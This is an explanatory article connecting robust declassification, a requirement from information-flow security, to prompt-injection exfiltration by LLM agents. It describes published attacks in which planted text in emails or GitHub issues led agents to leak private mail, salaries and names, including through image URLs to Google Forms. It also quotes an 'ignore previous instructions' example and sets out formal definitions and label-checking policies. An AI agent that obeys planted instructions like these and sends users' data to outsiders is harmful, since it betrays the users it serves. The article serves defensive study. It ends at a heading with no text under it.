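# Robust declassification and data exfiltration by prompt injection

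## How planted text makes an agent send out private data

Robust declassification is a requirement from information-flow security, the branch of computer security that deals with where data may travel in a system. A system that meets the requirement can release private data, but an attacker cannot influence what it releases or whether it releases anything. Researchers developed the idea for conventional programs, but it now also matters for agents, which are language models run in a loop that can call tools such as email, web requests or a shell. Many agents can read their user's private files and messages, and they also read web pages, emails and bug reports that strangers wrote.

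In a prompt injection attack, a stranger plants text in data the agent reads, and this text makes the model follow the stranger's instructions. The attack achieves exfiltration if private data then reaches a recipient who isn't authorised to read it.

### The agent loop

Most agents work in roughly the way that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out:

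1. The application sends the model the conversation so far, with a description of each available tool.
2. The model produces either a reply to the user or a request to call a tool with particular arguments.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the application runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The application queries the model again with the longer conversation, and so on until the model produces a final reply.

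The model requests an email by producing text, and the application decides whether to send it. Before each query, the application turns the whole conversation into a single string. Markers in the string show which parts came from the user and which from a tool, but nothing forces the model to treat tool results only as data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that language models treat everything in the prompt as potential instructions.

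In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. The agent calls its email-reading tool, which adds the messages to the conversation. One of them is from an outside attacker, who has written in it an instruction to ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address. If the model follows the planted instruction, it next requests a call to the email-sending tool, with the attacker's address as the recipient and a private message as the body.

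The application detects nothing wrong, because the call is well formed and the user gave the agent permission to read and send mail. Developers train models to resist such instructions and filter the models' input. Costa and colleagues object that these defences are probabilistic, so they may catch this email without guaranteeing that they will catch the next one.

### Documented leaks

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a leak that closely resembles the example, in an email application with an AI assistant called Superhuman. The user asked for a summary of the last hour's mail, and an unopened email in the inbox contained planted instructions. The private data was the rest of the inbox, including financial, legal and medical messages. A single response leaked partial contents of more than 40 emails.

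The attack sent the emails out through an image request. Google Forms accepts answers written into a web address, and opening the address submits the form. The planted text led the assistant to build such an address for the attacker's form, fill it with the contents of the emails, and put it in its reply as the address of an image. When the user's browser tried to load the image, it submitted the form. Superhuman allowed its application to load images only from certain sites, but Google's document site was one of them. PromptArmor, a security company, reported the problem on 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features three days later. PromptArmor also found that the form trick worked in OpenAI's Codex, where an outside email again caused the user's mail to leak.

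In the GitHub case, the agent leaked data by publishing it. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and it offers a server through which agents can work on them. The server uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. In the attack shown in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), an issue contained instructions for the agent, and the user only asked the agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. Ntousakis's *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (2026) describes each call in such an attack. The agent lists the issues, lists every repository it can access, reads each repository's description file, and writes what it found into the public repository. In Invariant Labs' demonstration, the published data included the names of private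 projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary.

Invariant Labs stress that every tool in this chain was trustworthy and worked as designed, so GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. The agent's desktop application asked the user to confirm each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow" and stop reviewing the calls. GitHub (2025) later acknowledged that attackers can use issues and comments to trick agents into pasting credentials into tool calls, and began scanning calls that involve public repositories for credentials. This scan is useful, but it would presumably miss other private data, such as a salary.

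EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best known of these leaks. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mail, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), the attack could extract anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files Copilot had fetched. Copilot could not send email on its own, but here too an automatically loaded image sent the data out. Ravia's team at Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public on 11 June.

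The finders' accounts differ on whether a customer could have prevented the attack. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have helped. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak M365 Copilot Vulnerability* mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting would presumably have kept the attacker's email out, but it would also stop Copilot from helping with mail from customers.

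After one route was fixed, the same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more such chains in the same product on 3 December 2026. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each began with an email the victim never opened. Microsoft has patched all three.

All of these leaks are researchers' demonstrations, and Microsoft says that neither EchoLeak nor ReLeak affected any customer. They show that the attacks work on real products, but not how often people have lost data to them. Criminals are at least trying something similar. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

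The developer Simon Willison has kept a running record of such cases. In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, he calls the combination they share the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He advises removing one of the three. This works, but an assistant that handles email needs all three to do its job, so a less drastic defense is worth looking for.

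### What the attacker can do

Any guarantee depends on assumptions about the attacker. Costa and colleagues assume that an attacker can tamper with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and can observe the effects of some tool calls, but does not directly see the model's prompts or responses. They treat the user's messages, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the model itself as trustworthy.

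In the Project X example, the attacker writes one email and watches one inbox, but cannot choose what the user asks or when. Reddy and Gujral describe a similar situation in EchoLeak, where the attacker has no access to Copilot and relies on the employee using it occasionally during normal work.

An agent can send out data through tools that seem only to read, not just through email. When it searches the web, the search provider sees what it looked for, and when it requests a page, the page's owner sees that somebody wanted it. Superhuman's assistant could fetch web pages to answer questions, and PromptArmor showed that an attacker could make it fetch an address with the user's private mail added to the end.

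### Labels for secrecy and trust

To reason about these attacks, one needs two labels for each piece of data. A confidentiality label records who may read the data, and in its simplest form is either L for public or H for secret. An integrity label records whether an attacker could have influenced the data, and in its simplest form is either T for trusted or U for untrusted. An accurate email from a stranger is still U, because integrity in this sense doesn't depend on whether the data is true.

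Agents constantly combine data, and the result needs a label. Information-flow researchers use the join of the input labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as each of them. With the simple labels, L ⊔ H = H and T ⊔ U = U, so the result is secret if any input is secret and untrusted if any input is untrusted.

A more informative confidentiality label lists the authorised readers. If A, B and C may read one document while B, C and D may read another, a text that draws on both is safe only for people who could have read both:

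{A,B,C} ⊔ {B,C,D} = {A,B,C} ∩ {B,C,D} = {B,C}

The list gets shorter as the data gets more secret. Integrity labels can also list people, but they list everyone who might have written part of the data, and the join is the union. If the same two sets were lists of possible writers, the combined text would be labeled {A,B,C,D}, because any of the four could have contributed to it.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies reader lists to a case with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who may not see them yet, has also written to Alex. Once the agent has read both messages, anything it writes carries the label {Alex,Priya} ∩ {Alex,Marco} = {Alex}. Marco would therefore be an outside recipient, meaning someone who is not an authorised reader of the data. If Priya had copied Marco in, the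 label would be {Alex,Marco} and the agent could reply to him.

Putting the two kinds of label together gives a combined label, written here with integrity first. There are four in the simplest form:

| Combined label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (T,L) | trusted and public | the user's request, by default |
| (T,H) | trusted and secret | a record from a company database |
| (U,L) | untrusted and public | a page from the open web |
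| (U,H) | untrusted and secret | a mailbox with private messages and one from a stranger |

Costa and colleagues label a user's request public by default, but allow other labels when the request contains something sensitive.

The context label is the same join applied to everything the model has read so far in a task. In the Project X example, it starts at (T,L), when the conversation contains only the user's request, and becomes (U,H) once the mailbox is added. A context can become (U,H) even if no single item in it is both untrusted and secret. Microsoft labels issues from public GitHub repositories (U,L) and the contents of private ones (T,H), so an agent that has read both is working in a (U,H) context. The agent in the GitHub attack was in such a context just before it published the user's salary.

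### Why secrecy cannot be absolute

The obvious requirement for such a system is that it never release secrets. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined this precisely as noninterference, which requires that secret inputs have no effect on what an observer without clearance sees. To test a deterministic program, one runs it twice with the same public inputs and different secret ones. If the public outputs ever differ, the program fails. In the email example, one would replace the private messages with other private messages and check that nobody without clearance could tell.

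Noninterference rules out some subtle leaks because it does not let the sequence of an agent's web visits depend on a secret. Willison described one such leak in the Claude chat application in July 2026. The application's web tool could not visit addresses the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and planted text asking the assistant to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Paul's site supplied every address the tool visited, but the order of the visits revealed the name. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

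Most useful work also violates noninterference. Even a login screen does, since its response depends on whether the password is right. For agents, Costa and colleagues conclude that the requirement would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read a secret. An agent that had looked at the user's calendar could not search the web for a restaurant. In the Project X example, the agent could not send the summary the user asked for if the manager was not copied on the project emails. The summary depends on what those emails say, so sending it would reveal something about them to a person outside their reader lists.

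Practical systems therefore allow declassification, a deliberate release of secret data to someone its label would exclude. The user who asks for a summary to go to the manager is declassifying it. The counterpart for integrity is endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat untrusted data as trusted for some purpose. If the user tells the agent to reply to whoever sent the latest invoice, the agent has to rely on a reply address from an email that a stranger may have written.

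A system that allows declassification can't treat every release to an outside recipient as an attack. The agent uses the same tool to send secret text to the manager in the summary and to the attacker in the private message, and neither recipient is on the text's reader list. But the user's request caused the first call, and a stranger's email caused the second.

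## What robust declassification requires

Robust declassification distinguishes the summary the user asked for from the attacker's theft by looking at who could influence each release. Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed it in the 2001 conference paper *Robust Declassification*. In the abstract, they call a system robust if an attacker cannot exploit its declassification channels to obtain more confidential information than anyone intended to release. Systems that satisfy a property like noninterference are automatically robust. For other systems, robustness depends on both confidentiality and integrity.

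Zdancewic and Myers modelled a system as an abstract machine that moves from state to state. Their 2001 definition of robustness compares every attacker with a passive version of the same attacker, which watches the system but does nothing to it (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026, *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*). The system is robust if the active attacker never learns more than the passive one.

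Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, extended the idea from abstract machines to programs in a small programming language, which let them check a program's text for robustness before running it. They had in mind the practical case of a program split across several computers, some of which an attacker might control.

### Whether and what

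Their first example is a single line:

```
if x then y := declassify(z)
```

Here z is secret, while x and y are public. The declassify operation returns z unchanged and only marks the release as deliberate. The program violates noninterference, because y reveals z whenever x is true, but the programmer intended this release.

An attacker who can change x decides whether the release happens. Suppose x records whether the owner of z has agreed to share it. The attacker can then set x to true and obtain z without the owner's agreement.

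An attacker who can change z decides what the program releases. Even an attacker who cannot read z might be able to copy another secret into it. If z should contain a postcode and the attacker replaces it with a bank balance, the program publishes the bank balance, although the owner agreed to release only the postcode. Researchers call this laundering, because the secret leaves through a channel meant for legitimate releases.

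If the attacker can change neither variable, the release is robust, since nothing else in the program affects it.

Ordinary access control would not help much against either attack. It can stop the attacker from running declassify directly, but in both attacks the trusted program runs it. Myers and colleagues point out that robustness is stronger because it also rules out indirect influence.

Robustness also makes a system easier to analyze. No attack can make a robust system release more than it would if the attacker did nothing, so an analyst only has to examine what the system releases without an attack, instead of considering every possible attack. The analyst still has to judge whether those releases are acceptable, because robustness doesn't limit how much they reveal.

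### The 2006 definition

Myers and colleagues describe an attacker by what it can read and what it can change. Every variable has one of the four combined labels. The attacker can read and change (U,L) variables, read but not change (T,L) variables, and change but not read (U,H) variables. It can neither read nor change (T,H) variables.

The program consists of trusted code with holes, written [•], where the attacker can insert their own code. The inserted code cannot write to trusted variables or contain `declassify`. If it could declassify anything, the attacker could release every secret directly.

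A program c[•] is robust if the following holds for all M₁, M₂, a and a′:

⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ ≅ ⟨M₂, c[a]⟩ ⟹ ⟨M₁, c[a′]⟩ ≈ ⟨M₂, c[a′]⟩

The symbols have these meanings:

- M₁ and M₂ are two possible starting memories, which give a value to every variable. The interesting pairs differ only in their secrets.
- a and a′ are two attacks. Each supplies a piece of code for every hole.
- ⟨M₁, c[a]⟩ is the run that starts from memory M₁ with attack a in the holes.
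- ≅ means that both runs finish and that the attacker sees the same sequence of public values in each.
- ≈ means that the attacker sees the same sequence if both runs finish. If either run goes on forever, the condition counts as met.

Robust declassification requires that an attacker who cannot tell two secrets apart with one attack cannot tell them apart with any other. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes this as all attacks being equally good, so the attacker has no control over the release.

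To apply this to the one-line program, put a hole in front of it and let x be untrusted. Suppose that z is either 5 or 9 and that y starts at 0. There are four runs to compare, and the table gives the final value of y in each:

| Attack | z = 5 | z = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| set x to false | 0 | 0 |
| set x to true | 5 | 9 |

The attacker can distinguish the two secrets with the attack in the bottom row but not with the attack in the top row, so the program is not robust. If x were trusted, the attacker's code could not change it, so either every attack would reveal z or none would. The definition accepts both outcomes.

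*Secure Typed Languages* (Meyers, 2019), a set of notes on lectures by Myers with the surname misspelt, gives the number of runs needed as one for ordinary correctness, two for noninterference and four for robust declassification. Robust declassification needs two more runs than noninterference because it concerns whether the attacker's behaviour affects the leak, rather than whether a secret leaks at all.

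It may seem simpler to compare each attack with doing nothing. Myers and colleagues give a program that shows why this would fail:

```
x := 1
[•]
while x > 0 do skip
if x = 0 then y := declassify(z)
```

The instruction skip does nothing, and x is untrusted. Without interference, the program loops forever. An attacker who sets x to −1 ends the loop, but the program releases nothing. An attacker who sets x to 0 ends the loop and gets z. The program would pass a test that compared attacks only with undisturbed runs, because those runs never finish and so never satisfy ≅. Comparing the two attacks with each other shows that the attacker controls whether z is released.

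### Programs that never finish

The definition uses the stricter comparison ≅ on the left because some attacks reduce what the attacker can observe. An attacker who fills a hole with an endless loop might see less than one who only watches. All secrets look alike after such an attack, and it would be unfair to fail the program just because a more competent attacker can tell them apart.

The lenient comparison ≈ on the right has a drawback. Askarov and Myers objected in a conference paper that existing definitions count any program that never terminates as robust, even if it releases information improperly while it runs. Servers are supposed to run indefinitely, so the definitions were not useful for analyzing them. Their later paper, *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity* (2011), proposed a different framework, which describes security in terms of what the attacker's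 influence allows the attacker to learn.

An attacker can also leak a secret through non-termination. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) gives the example of a phone app that shows nearby attractions on a map. The app's server should learn only the user's region, while code from the app's developer uses the exact location to draw the map on the phone. Information-flow checks can stop this code from sending the exact location to the server. But the code could deliberately hang only in some locations, and the server might notice that the app had stopped communicating.

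Banning all leaks of this kind would break the app, because a poor signal can also make it hang and reveal a little about where the user is. Cecchetti instead defines a version of robust declassification for these leaks that accepts the accidental hang and rejects the malicious one. Cecchetti also checked all the proofs by computer and knew of no earlier machine-checked statement of robust declassification.

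### The typing rule

Myers and colleagues give typing rules that a compiler can apply to a program's text, because nobody could test the 2006 definition by running the program with every pair of memories and every pair of attacks.

The rules track a program-counter label, pc, which records what influenced whether the program reached a given line. Inside the branch of "if x then ...", for example, pc includes the label of x. If x is untrusted, pc is untrusted throughout the branch, because an attacker may have caused the program to take that branch.

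The rule for declassification is:

```
e has label ℓ′     ℓ ⊔ pc ⊑ Γ(v)     I(ℓ) = I(ℓ′)     pc and ℓ′ are trusted
---------------------------------------------------------------------------
              the compiler accepts  v := declassify(e, ℓ)
```

The conditions are above the line. The statement takes an expression e with label ℓ′, lowers its secrecy to give it the label ℓ, and stores it in the variable v. Γ(v) is the label of v, and ⊑ means "is no more restrictive than", so v's label must be at least as restrictive as the labels of both the released data and the circumstances of the release. The integrity part of the label, I(ℓ), must stay the same because declassification changes who may read the data but doesn't make it more trustworthy.

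The last condition matters most for robustness. A trusted pc means the attacker cannot influence whether the release happens, and a trusted ℓ′ means the attacker cannot influence what the program releases. In the one-line example, the compiler rejects the program if either x or z is untrusted.

Another rule allows a hole only where pc is public. Otherwise the attacker could learn a secret without any declassification, by observing whether the inserted code had run.

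Myers and colleagues prove that every program that satisfies the rules is robust, but some robust programs break the rules. The program "if x then y := declassify(z − z)" is harmless even if the attacker controls x, because it always releases 0, but the compiler would reject it for an untrusted x. A check that uses labels and not values will reject some safe programs.

An earlier rule had the opposite problem. Zdancewic published a type system for robust declassification in 2003 that required a trusted pc but did not require trusted data. Myers and colleagues show what it missed with a program that amounts to this, with some variables renamed:

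```
[•]
if x then y := s1 else y := s2
w := declassify(y)
```

The variables x, y, s1 and s2 are (U,H), and w is (U,L). The last line runs whatever the value of x, so its pc is trusted and the 2003 rule accepts it. But an attacker who can overwrite x can choose which secret ends up in w.

For example, suppose s1 is 1 in both memories, and s2 is 2 in one and 3 in the other. If the attacker sets x to true, w is 1 in both. If the attacker sets x to false, w is 2 in one and 3 in the other, so the attacker can tell the memories apart. The 2006 rule rejects the program because y is untrusted.

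The printed definition covers only what Myers and colleagues call "fair" attacks, which touch only variables that the attacker can both read and write. Taken literally, it misses the attack in this example, because the attacker writes to x without being able to read it. The paper's proof covers a broader class of attacks that includes this one, so the guarantee for programs that pass the rules still holds against it.

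### Laundering a secret through a password checker

A password checker inevitably releases a little information about passwords, which its designers accept. An attacker could exploit this release by getting the checker to process some other secret as if it were a password.

Myers and colleagues consider a checker of the kind used in Unix. The system does not store the password itself. It joins the password to a public string called a salt, applies a one-way hash function, and stores the result. To test a guess, it hashes the guess with the same salt, declassifies that hash and compares it with the stored one. Calling this procedure match, they write the attack as follows:

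```
[•]
match(hash(x, 0), 0, y, hashR, matchR)
if matchR then z := 1 else z := 0
```

The secret x has nothing to do with passwords and is labelled (T,H). The attacker's guess y is labelled (U,L), and the salt is 0. The first argument of match is the hash of x instead of the usual stored password hash. The procedure puts the hash of y into hashR and sets matchR to true if the two hashes agree. The program therefore tests whether x equals y and records the answer in z, which the attacker can read.

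Suppose that x is either 2 or 3, and that the attacker guesses 0 or 2. The final values of z are:

| Attack | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| guess 0 | 0 | 0 |
| guess 2 | 1 | 0 |

A guess of 0 is wrong for both values of x, so the attacker can't tell them apart. A guess of 2 is right for one value and wrong for the other. The program is not robust, because two secrets that look the same under one attack look different under another. An attacker who could run the program repeatedly would eventually find x by trying the possible values one by one.

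The typing rule rejects the program because match declassifies a hash of y, which is untrusted. The call to match is at a trusted point in the program, so only the condition on the data prevents the attack. Myers and colleagues add that security models that ignore where data comes from often allow this attack. Typical versions of intransitive noninterference, which roughly requires secrets to leave only by approved routes, classify the program as secure because the secret does leave by an approved route.

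Meyers describes a variant in which the attacker overwrites the stored password with another secret and then tests guesses against it. In the one-line program, this corresponds to changing z.

The rule would also reject an ordinary login if the person typing the guess counted as an attacker. Myers and colleagues avoid this in their basic example by treating the user's password as trusted input. That assumption doesn't hold for a login page open to strangers, which therefore needs endorsement.

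A compiler can respond to a bad declassification without rejecting the whole program. *The Duality of Information Flow* (2026) presents a password checker in which the declassify operation works normally with trusted data but has no effect in an untrusted setting. There, the result stays as secret as the password and the rest of the program cannot use it, so an attacker guessing passwords by brute force gets nothing back.

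### When everyone is a possible attacker

The 2006 definition assumes one attacker whose powers are known in advance. That assumption fits poorly when several people share a system and do not trust each other. In *Decentralized Robustness*, Chong and Myers (2006) use the example of a program that runs ten auctions in a row. In each auction, Alice and Bob submit secret bids to an auctioneer. After both have bid, the program declassifies the bids and works out the winner.

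Alice worries that Bob might cause the program to release her bid before he has submitted his own, so that he can always win by the smallest possible margin. She also worries that he might change what the program has stored as her bid, so that it publishes her credit card number or her bid for the next auction. Bob has the same worries about Alice, and both might worry about the auctioneer.

Chong and Myers therefore require robustness from every participant's point of view and against every other participant. They use labels in which each list of readers or writers has an owner. Alice's list allows only her and the auctioneer to read her bid. Bob doesn't have to respect this list, because a participant has to respect a list only if its owner has authority to act for that participant.

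For a release that changes the label of some data from L_from to L_to, the condition is that for every participant p and every q in readers(p, L_to):

q ∈ readers(p, L_from), or both q ∉ writers(p, pc) and q ∉ writers(p, L_from)

The set readers(p, L) contains everyone who may read the data according to p, and writers(p, L) contains everyone who might have influenced it according to p. The condition requires that anyone who gains access through the release must not have influenced the data or the decision to release it. Zdancewic later gave a shorter version of the requirement on the decision, which is that everyone whose restrictions the release weakens must trust that decision.

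From Alice's point of view, only she and the auctioneer can read her bid before its release, and everyone can read it afterwards. Only she and the auctioneer could have influenced the bid or the timing of its release. The release passes the check because the auctioneer could already read the bid and Bob, who gains access to it, had no influence. If Alice trusts the auctioneer, she can be confident that the release will reveal only her bid and only at the right time. If the program instead decided that bidding was over by reading a variable that Bob could set, Bob would be among the writers for pc and the check would fail.

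This version also relaxes the original rule in one respect. Myers and colleagues required trusted data and a trusted program point for every declassification, whereas Chong and Myers require them only if the release reveals something to the attacker in question. This avoids pointless rejections, but it lets Bob influence a release that only Carol can read. If Bob and Carol are working together, the labels need to reflect that.

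A compiler often cannot know who will be authorised to act for whom when the program runs, so it cannot prove that someone is missing from a list of writers. Chong and Myers avoid this problem by converting lists of writers into lists of readers. The compiler then checks that anyone who could have influenced the release and can read the data afterwards was already an authorised reader. They prove that a program that passes is robust against all attackers, and added the rules to Jif, a programming language with built-in security labels.

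### Matching every active attacker with a passive one

In 2026, Kanniwadi and Myers restated robust declassification in a form closer to the original idea. They used the real-ideal paradigm from cryptography, in which one proves that a system is secure by showing that a weaker attacker could have achieved the same result as any real attacker, so the real attacker's additional powers don't help.

For robust declassification, the weaker attacker is a passive one, who can read public variables but leaves the untrusted ones alone. A program c satisfies the requirement if:

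∀ A_r ∈ Atk_real. ∃ A_i ∈ Atk_rd. ⟦c | A_r⟧ ≈ ⟦c | A_i⟧

Atk_real is the set of all attackers, and Atk_rd is the set of passive ones. ⟦c | A⟧ is the behaviour of program c when it runs alongside attacker A, including the program's trusted outputs and anything the attacker announces. The announcements measure what the attacker has learned, because an attacker who knows more can announce more. The symbol ≈ means that two behaviours match for every possible starting memory, ignoring leaks through non-termination and steps in which nothing visible happens.

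The order of the quantifiers matters. One has to choose the passive attacker A_i before knowing the secrets, and the same A_i has to work for all of them, so it cannot succeed through a lucky guess at the secret.

Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate a violation of robust declassification with the statement p := u * s, where p is public, s is secret and u is an untrusted variable that starts at zero. A passive attacker always sees p = 0, but an active attacker can set u to 1, read s from p and announce it. No passive attacker can make the same announcement for every value of s, so the program is not robust.

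Their attackers are also more capable than those of 2006. They can act at every step of the program, not only in marked holes, and they can change an untrusted variable in a way that depends on secrets they cannot see. This is realistic, since a Unix process can add text to the end of a file that it has permission to write to but not to read.

Kanniwadi and Myers say the restatement repairs two weaknesses. One is that later definitions depend on annotations. Applying them requires recording each declassification or endorsement as a special event while the program runs, so the verdict depends partly on how the program is written and not only on what it does. Their example is an auction program that always returns 0. No bidder can affect the result, but the 2017 definition of nonmalleable flow, a stricter relative of robust declassification, rejects the program because of an endorsement in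 the code. The new version of that definition accepts it.

They also direct this criticism at the 2006 paper, but it seems to fit the 2017 definition much better. The basic 2006 definition compares the public values an attacker sees, and mentions declassify only to keep it out of the attacker's code.

The more serious weakness concerns inept attackers, who fail to use the powers they have. Kanniwadi and Myers adapt this program from the 2017 paper:

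```
if s then p := u1 else p := 1 − u2
```

The secret s is true or false, p is public, and the untrusted variables u1 and u2 start at zero. Someone who only watches sees p = 0 if s is true and p = 1 if s is false, and so learns s completely. An active attacker can't learn more, so the program ought to count as robust.

Now suppose an attacker sets u1 to 1 and leaves u2 at 0. Then p is 1 whatever the value of s, so the attacker learns nothing. Under the four-run definition, this counts against the program because the two secrets look alike under one attack and different under another. The 2006 definition excludes attackers who make the program run forever, but this attack lets it finish, so the definition wrongly classifies the program as not robust. Later versions are complicated because they add a condition that only "relevant" attacks count.

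The new definition doesn't need an exception. The passive attacker learns s by watching, and can then work out what any active attacker would have seen and announce the same thing. It can match even the inept attacker by ignoring what it knows.

The 2001 definition was already close to this. It required the passive attacker to be the original attacker with all interference removed, whereas Kanniwadi and Myers accept any passive attacker that produces the same behaviour. In their version, an attacker also must not be able to change the program's trusted outputs, because these are part of the behaviour that has to match.

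Compile-time checking still works with the new definition. Kanniwadi and Myers prove that if a program passes their typing rules, a real attacker is no more powerful than one who can interfere only at endorsements and read only the results of declassifications. If the program has no endorsements, the attacker can't usefully interfere, and robust declassification follows. They checked the proofs by computer, in about 5,000 lines of code. Like Chong and Myers, they cover several participants who distrust each other. If Bob is the real attacker, the weaker attacker who matches him must have Bob's access and nobody else's.

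Their result still does not cover leaks through non-termination, and it applies only to programs that always behave the same way given the same inputs and the same attacker. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a full treatment of agents would need a probabilistic version, which Kanniwadi and Myers leave for future work.

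## Exfiltration as a violation of robust declassification

The definition of robust declassification refers to a trusted program, an attack and a release, and each has a counterpart in an agent. The trusted program is everything an attacker cannot change: the user's request, the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and the code that runs the loop. Its holes are the points where the application adds text that a stranger may have written, and an attack fills those holes with planted text. The attacker observes whatever reaches them, such as mail in their own inbox or requests to their own website. Every call that sends data out is a possible declassification.

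These calls include web requests that seem to be read-only. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent command shell with built-in label checks that treats all such requests as outgoing data. It mentions OpenAI agents that wrote to a public wiki even though they had permission only to read the web.

Myers and colleagues did not allow `declassify` in the attacker's code. Planted text is limited in the same way. An email cannot call a tool, so the attacker has to get the trusted agent to do it. In a conventional program, this requires a flaw, such as a branch that tests an untrusted variable. But an agent's model reads the planted text with everything else before it chooses each call, so almost any call could depend on what the attacker wrote.

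### Four runs of the email example

In the Project X example, the user wants a summary of some emails sent to the manager, and a planted instruction tells the agent to send the top email in the mailbox to the attacker. Suppose that the top email contains a salary offer of either $50,000 or $90,000. The attacker can write either a harmless note about the project or the malicious email. If the model follows planted instructions, the attacker's inbox receives the following:

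| Attacker's email | Offer is $50,000 | Offer is $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | nothing | nothing |
| malicious | $50,000 | $90,000 |

The test compares the two runs in each row. With the harmless email, the attacker receives nothing in either run and cannot tell the offers apart. With the malicious email, the runs differ and the attacker can tell them apart. The agent violates robust declassification because changing the attack lets the attacker distinguish two secrets that previously looked alike.

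Comparing the runs in a column shows only that the attacker influenced the agent, which is not a violation in itself. If the planted text had told the agent to reply "hello", the attacker would have received "hello" whatever the offer was. The attacker would have hijacked the agent, which could be serious, but would have learned nothing about the salary.

Researchers who measure attacks use a similar test. *The Framing Gap* (2026) describes a laboratory in which an agent has a made-up secret in its context, instructions to protect it, and mock tools that only record their arguments. An attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in a clean run and leaks it in a matching run with planted text. The clean run rules out agents that would have leaked the secret anyway. The experiment presumably doesn't need to be repeated with a different secret, because a made-up one is unlikely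 to turn up in a tool call by chance. But a test that only looked for the secret itself would miss some leaks, such as those in Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, where no single request contained the user's name.

### Sending a secret on purpose

Now suppose the user asks the agent to send a tax return to an outside accountant, who is not among the file's authorised readers. The agent reads only the request and the file, so its context label is (T,H). To make the test strict, suppose the attacker can also read the accountant's mail. The attacker then sees:

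| Attacker's email | Income is $50,000 | Income is $90,000 |
|---|---|---|
| harmless | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| malicious | $50,000 | $90,000 |

This violates noninterference because the accountant's mail depends on a secret. But it satisfies robust declassification, because the agent never opens the attacker's email, so the attacker learns the same amount whatever the email says. The accountant's poor security is a problem for the user, but the attacker did not cause the release.

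The result would change if the agent searched the mailbox for the accountant's address. A malicious email could then supply a different address or ask for a second file. The agent would fail the four-run test even if the email only persuaded it to send nothing, because an observer could tell the two incomes apart under the harmless email but not under the attack. Kanniwadi and Myers identified this as the problem of inept attackers, and it seems wrong to count such a failure as a leak.

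### A rule for a single call

Nobody can run an agent on every possible email and secret. Labels provide a practical check, as they do for conventional programs, but this check rejects some safe behaviour.

The typing rule of Myers and colleagues allows a declassification only if the attacker could not have influenced the data being declassified or whether the program reached the line that declassifies it. In an agent, the model's decision to make a tool call corresponds to reaching that line, and the call's arguments are the data. In a simple agent, the model chooses both after reading the whole conversation, so both have the context label.

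Costa and colleagues define two policies for FIDES, their agent design with label checks. The integrity policy permits a consequential call only if the decision and all the arguments are trusted. The confidentiality policy permits a call that sends data out only if every recipient is an authorised reader of that data. Write I for the join of the integrity labels of the decision and the arguments, S for the set of authorised readers, and R for the set of recipients. The policies are then:

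- integrity: I = T
- confidentiality: R ⊆ S

A call declassifies something only if R contains somebody outside S. Robust declassification restricts only such releases, so it needs I = T only in that case. A call is therefore acceptable if:

I = T or R ⊆ S

Chong and Myers had given their condition the same form in 2006, when they required trust only if somebody gained access through the release.

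The table applies each policy to the four combined labels. The cases with secret data involve an outside recipient, and everyone is authorised to read the public data.

| Combined label | Integrity only | Confidentiality only | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (T,L) | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| (T,H) | allow | block | allow | block |
| (U,L) | block | allow | allow | block |
| (U,H) | block | block | block | block |

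"Either" blocks calls only in a (U,H) context. In a (T,H) context the agent has read nothing an attacker could have written, and in a (U,L) context it has no secrets to leak. In practice, blocking a call can mean asking the user to approve it.

All four policies block the bottom row. If the labels were correct and the application checked the call, any of them would therefore have stopped the GitHub attack, in which the agent published a salary from a (U,H) context. For exfiltration, the policies differ mostly in how much legitimate work they block. "Both" gives the strongest guarantee but stops the agent from sending the tax return to the accountant.

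"Either" also blocks the summary in the Project X example if the manager was not copied on the emails. The mailbox contains a stranger's message, so the context is (U,H) by the time the agent writes to anyone. The summary and the theft therefore have the same label, and a rule that checks only the context label cannot distinguish them. The labels can differ only if the application keeps the stranger's text from influencing the model's decisions.

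The rule prevents attackers from causing releases, but an attacker can still use it to block one. If a mailbox contains only messages from trusted colleagues, one email from a stranger may be enough to make the context untrusted and so stop the release.

### Two policies with the same name

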